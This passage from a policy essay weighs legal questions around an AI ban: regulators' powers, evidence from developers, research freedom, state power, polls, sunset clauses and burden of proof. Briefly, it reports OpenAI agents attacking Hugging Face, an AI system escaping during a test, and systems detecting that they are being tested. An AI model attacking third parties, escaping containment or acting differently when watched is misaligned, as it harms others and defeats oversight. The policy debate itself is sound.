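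Britain has not settled who would hold such powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026) notes that regulators cannot test systems before release or block them. The committee wants a single independent regulator, prior approval for high-risk systems, and bans on some uses after a public consultation. The government made no commitments by the deadline for its response, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

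### When developers supply the evidence

For years, makers of lead additives refused to accept growing evidence that exhaust fumes added significantly to people's lead exposure. The D.C. Circuit observed that Congress gave the decision to the EPA so that a more objective body could weigh that evidence.

AI companies likewise hold most of the evidence about their own models. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. The last point is the strongest, given how much evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment. But METR does provide some real scrutiny. It has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including how many of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

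Making developers prove safety can worsen the conflict of interest, because they then produce the evidence that decides their own case. Drug companies have the same conflict because they pay for their own trials, but American regulators can review the design, examine the raw data and inspect the sites. An AI regulator would similarly need the power to choose the tests, keep some of them secret until they are run, and receive complete records. It should check campaigners' evidence just as carefully, since an organisation that has spent years calling for a halt has its reputation at stake.

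### Freedom of research

Under Article 13 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". But the Charter permits limits on this freedom if they are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. States already forbid some research, such as attempts to clone a person.

A ban on publishing an algorithm needs a far stronger justification than a cap on training compute, because it restricts what people may say. A compute cap restricts the use of very large machines, much as a licence restricts the use of a reactor. A publication ban may also fail. In 1979 the American government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

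MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as computing power, so it has to meet the harder test. The limits on research threaten intellectual freedom more than any other part of the plan, but without them algorithmic progress could make a cap on computing power ineffective within a few years.

### Fear of state power

Haldar argues in *AI doomers will doom us* that enforcing a prohibition would require "an all-seeing police state". Governments would have to look inside every data centre, and they would eventually have to police all computing because people could also train models on ordinary processors.

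In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supporters of a ban respond that governments already ban dangerous technologies and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They argue that a ban today need not be particularly invasive, because a leading model still needs an extraordinary number of specialised chips. They accept that serious AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving.

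The reply is convincing about a ban on large training runs today. Haldar's fear applies to a later stage, when dangerous AI work needs little hardware. But preventing that stage means holding back chips and algorithms across the whole economy, a much larger use of state power than what supporters call "banning one additional tech".

Another concern is who would keep the technology. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against strict licensing of frontier models, argues that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has far more power than people who use it through a restricted service. It concludes that licensing would strengthen established companies and leave even governments knowing less than the firms they regulate. This is a stronger objection to licensing than to a ban that also binds governments, which is what the book proposes. A ban that exempted secret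 state programmes would combine the danger of powerful models with the danger of concentrated power, since officials would have models that nobody outside could match or study.

Legislators could limit abuse by restricting inspectors to chips and training records, requiring a warrant for anything more, and giving companies and researchers a quick appeal to a court.

### What the public thinks

American polls show widespread unease about AI. "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% say AI is developing too slowly. "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (Our World in Data, November 2026) compares five surveys and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very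 concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

None of these questions was about a ban. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a halt or only more testing, and the 73% includes people who are only "somewhat" concerned. A survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 came closer. 64% of respondents said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. But the institute campaigns for a prohibition, the figure combines two positions, and few people would favour building something before it is safe if the question mentions no downside to waiting.

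American opinion also cannot justify a worldwide ban. Ipsos's 32-country survey "Global Attitudes on AI 2026" found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

Polls can show legislators that a strict law would not defy the public, which weakens the complaint that a few alarmed experts are imposing their fears on everyone. They cannot replace a vote, because respondents have not heard the arguments and are not accountable for the result. A better survey would offer specific options, such as a two-year pause or a permanent ban, and state the likely downsides of each. A citizens' assembly would go further by having randomly chosen people question experts from all sides before making recommendations. Principle 10 of the Rio Declaration supports public participation on environmental questions, as well as public access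 to information and the courts.

### How a ban should end

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The American ban on many semi-automatic rifles began in 1994 and lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Such a clause keeps a ban from continuing after the reasons for it are gone, but it can also end a ban while the danger remains.

The risk that a halt will lapse grows with every renewal vote. Suppose a halt needs to last 30 years and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others. The halt has a 59% chance of lasting that long if votes are held every five years, and about a 5% chance if they are held every year. A sunset clause therefore suits a pause of a year or two much better than the decades-long halt MIRI expects.

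Under the European Commission's approach, a precautionary measure stays in force as long as the evidence is incomplete and the risk is too high for society to accept. Meanwhile, research must continue and officials must re-examine the measure regularly. In discussing Article 5.7, the Commission adds that governments should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays in the research or the review. An AI ban could follow this model with a published scientific review every two years and a compulsory vote whenever the reviewers recommend a change, so that legislators could not quietly ignore new evidence. The ban would stay in force unless they voted to change it.

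Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that European consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives, whose makers need approval first. Regulators may allow limited use for testing before approval. This exception works for medicines because a failed trial harms few people, but it would not work for an AI system that might escape during the test.

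Testing alone would rarely be enough to prove safety. To be 95% confident that a system fails less often than a rate *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* independent trials without a failure. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is three million trials, all realistic enough that the system does not detect that it is being tested. A state that has to prove danger may need only one serious failure. Whoever carries the burden of proof is therefore likely to lose when there is little evidence.

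A fair law could divide the burden of proof between the government and developers. The government would have to show reasonable grounds for the ban at the start, including why a milder measure would not be enough. Developers would then have to show that a particular system, or a limited step beyond today's models, is safe enough to allow. The authority would have to publish in advance what evidence it would accept. If it cannot describe any, the measure is a permanent ban, and legislators should debate and vote on it as one.
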